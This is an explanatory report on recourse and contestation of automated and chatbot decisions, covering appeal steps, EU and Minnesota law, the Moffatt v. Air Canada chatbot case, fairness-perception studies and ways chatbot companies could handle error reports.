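*Recourse* means changing your circumstances to get a different result next time. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more, she can try to earn more and reapply. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong, perhaps because the bank recorded her income incorrectly.

The bank's statement is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Such explanations are more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer's system would have accepted Kenji if he had had another year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he had been white. The fact about race gives him grounds to object, but an employer that chooses which fact to disclose has an obvious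 reason to tell him only about the experience, which helps him plan.

Disclosing every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical. A system might reject a non-white woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race, so testing each characteristic separately isn't enough. With five characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of their own tests.

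Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose a bank approves a loan when its model puts the chance of repayment above 80%. They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a rejection:

- **Incorrect information.** The bank recorded the applicant's income as too low, and the correct figure raises the estimate from 74% to 86%.
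- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank's model gives 78%, but another with just as much support gives 83%.
- **Neglected evidence.** The model did not consider the applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job, which would have changed the result.

Ordinary explanations of a model's behaviour are weaker grounds for an appeal. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about some similar applications, but it may still be right about hers.

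This approach suits negotiation, because the applicant doesn't have to persuade the bank to change its principles. By design, it doesn't cover disputes about those principles, such as whether 80% is too strict.

### The steps of an appeal

If any step of an appeal fails, a wrong decision can stay in place. The table draws on Alfrink and colleagues and on *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), in which Abiri calls for an impartial "second look" with published timelines.

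| Step | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know about the decision and her right to contest it | Nobody tells her |
| Reasons | An explanation and a justification of the decision | The institution claims the formula is a trade secret |
| Channel | A clear and affordable way to object | The process is too costly or confusing |
| Reviewer | Someone with the authority and information to change the decision | The reviewer defers to the AI |
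| Deadline | A reply in time to prevent further harm | The reply comes too late |
| Remedy | A new decision, a reversal or compensation | The institution promises a change but does not carry it out |
| Record | The inputs, rules and version of the model used | Nobody can reconstruct the decision |

Suppose an institution makes 100 wrong decisions. It notifies 90% of the people affected, 30% of those appeal, the reviewer reverses half of the appealed decisions, and the institution carries out 90% of the reversals. Only about 12 of the 100 errors are corrected. A perfect reviewer would raise that to about 24, while getting everyone who was notified to appeal would instead raise it to about 41, because improving the review does little for people who never appeal.

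Review can be the weakest step even when everyone appeals. Alfrink and colleagues warn that putting a person at the end of the process may not help if that person can't change the decision or sees only what the AI provides. A reviewer who followed the AI's wrong answers as often as people did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment would reject about four out of five justified appeals. Professional reviewers might do better, since they know from the appeal that the answer may be wrong, but puzzle experiments can't measure how much better.

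A possible remedy is for the reviewer to decide from the applicant's evidence before seeing the AI's decision. This step comes from the meal experiment, where answering first reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Reviewers can also replace right decisions with wrong ones, so institutions should compare reviewers' error rates with the AI's.

Winning an appeal may not be enough to get a system replaced. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they secured an agreement to replace the system. According to Pi and colleagues, the state still had not fully replaced it by 2026.

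### What the law requires

The EU and some US states give people rights to challenge certain automated decisions or get an explanation of them. These are the main EU provisions and one state example, as of December 2026:

| Law | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention and the right to contest certain fully automated decisions | Applies since May 2018 |
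| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions | Applies since August 2026, with a complication |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 to uses such as hiring |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | Reasons, and a new evaluation if the data was wrong | In force since July 2025 |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may therefore argue that the article doesn't apply because an employee made the final decision, even if that employee usually follows the AI. When the article does apply and the organisation bases the decision on a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person "to obtain human intervention",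 "to express his or her point of view" and "to contest the decision".

**Article 86 of the AI Act** partly closes this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. The organisation using the system has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the system's developer does not have this duty. Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reviewed.

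It is unclear how far people can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act. The amended *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and an organisation could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply.

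Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 14 should make reviewers more effective, but it does not give anyone a right to appeal.

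Minnesota's law covers profiling that contributes to significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. People can question the result, learn the reason for it and see the personal data used. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated, though the law does not require a person to do the re-evaluation. Where feasible, they can also learn what they could do to get a different decision, so the law covers both contestation and recourse.

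None of these laws gives the student a right to appeal against the chatbot's answer. If the university used AI to reject her application, some of these rights might apply, because that would be a decision about her. A wrong deadline from the chatbot is only information, even though she could lose the same place because of it.

### When an organisation has to answer for its chatbot

People can sometimes get compensation for a wrong answer through ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel.

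Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had pointed to the correct page in its defence, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another.

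A link to the right information therefore did not excuse the wrong answer. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, which served as the record an appeal needs. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case concerned a company's chatbot describing that company's own policy. A university whose own chatbot gave the wrong deadline would be in a similar position. It would be much harder to hold the university responsible for an answer from a general-purpose chatbot it did not run.

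### Do appeals make decisions seem fairer?

Giving people a way to appeal doesn't reliably make them feel that a decision was fair. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs in a 2020 experiment on social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision, but also to the use of automation and the aims of moderation, and a form for disputing one decision can't resolve the last two objections.

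Mireia Yurrita and colleagues got a more positive result in 2023, when they asked 267 people about loan decisions. The option to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect, so people may care more about being able to object to the system than about having someone supervise it.

In a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, people preferred quick reviews by a human that they could take part in. They thought a human review they could take part in was the fairest option, partly because they expected it to give them the best chance of a favourable outcome.

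All three studies measured perceptions, and people could feel heard even if an institution upheld most of its errors. The studies therefore can't show whether appeals corrected wrong decisions or left correct ones unchanged.

### How institutions respond to disputes

Pi and colleagues took their 43 cases from news coverage, academic studies and a public database of AI incidents. They identified six ways in which institutions resisted:

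| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said it only supplied hiring software and did not make hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | A US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York |
| Defend the algorithm | The UK's prime minister called the 2020 exam grades "robust" |
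| Withhold information | Idaho called its Medicaid formula a trade secret |
| Concede a little or delay | Arkansas adjusted care for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit |

Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions is another example of the first response. Some of these arguments failed in court, but fighting them still took time and money, which large institutions can usually spare more easily than the people challenging them.

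Four of the disputes ended within a year. Two of these involved chatbots that were shut down, the eating disorders charity's and a Korean companion called Lee-Luda. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a specific decision, and the institution had an inexpensive alternative. Other disputes lasted much longer. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI for its use of people's data, but the company largely avoided paying by arguing that it was outside their jurisdiction.

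The researchers chose well-documented public disputes, so the cases can't show how often institutions respond in these ways. Many complaints end without publicity, with or without a remedy. But the pattern helps explain why wrong chatbot answers rarely lead to formal disputes. The harm is often small for each person and hard to trace, even when the total is large.

### What chatbots could borrow

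A chatbot company could start with an error report that gets a reply, since minor errors such as a wrong date don't each need a tribunal. A thumbs-down button records dissatisfaction, but users usually can't tell whether anyone has considered their objection. A better form would ask which claim is wrong and what evidence shows it. The company would then tell the user when to expect a decision and later send a short explanation of the result. Abiri suggests plain-language letters of this kind for AI decisions with significant consequences.

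The cost of review would depend on how many people asked for it. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $1.67 at $20 an hour. If users reported one answer in every 1,000, review would add less than a fifth of a cent to the cost of each answer. But at that rate, a service that gave a billion answers a day would receive a million reports, which would cost about $1.7 million a day to review. It would have to group reports about the same error and give priority to those with good evidence or serious possible harm.

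A visible correction could help far more people than a single successful appeal. If 200 other applicants ask about the same deadline, one confirmed report could protect all of them. The company could mark last year's page as outdated in its search system, record the change in a public log and notify users who had already received the wrong date. To notify them, it would have to keep their conversations, which some users would reasonably refuse. The company should confirm each correction with an independent source so that people can't use false reports to replace right answers with wrong ones.

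**Access to a qualified person** would be most useful when an error could do serious harm. The university's chatbot could pass the student to an admissions officer, along with the disputed answer and its source. The officer could confirm the date and might have the authority to accept a late application if the student had already missed the deadline because of the chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot can't offer that remedy, but it could give the student the office's contact details and draft a short message asking for the correct date. The message shouldn't suggest 31 March, so that the officer is less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake.
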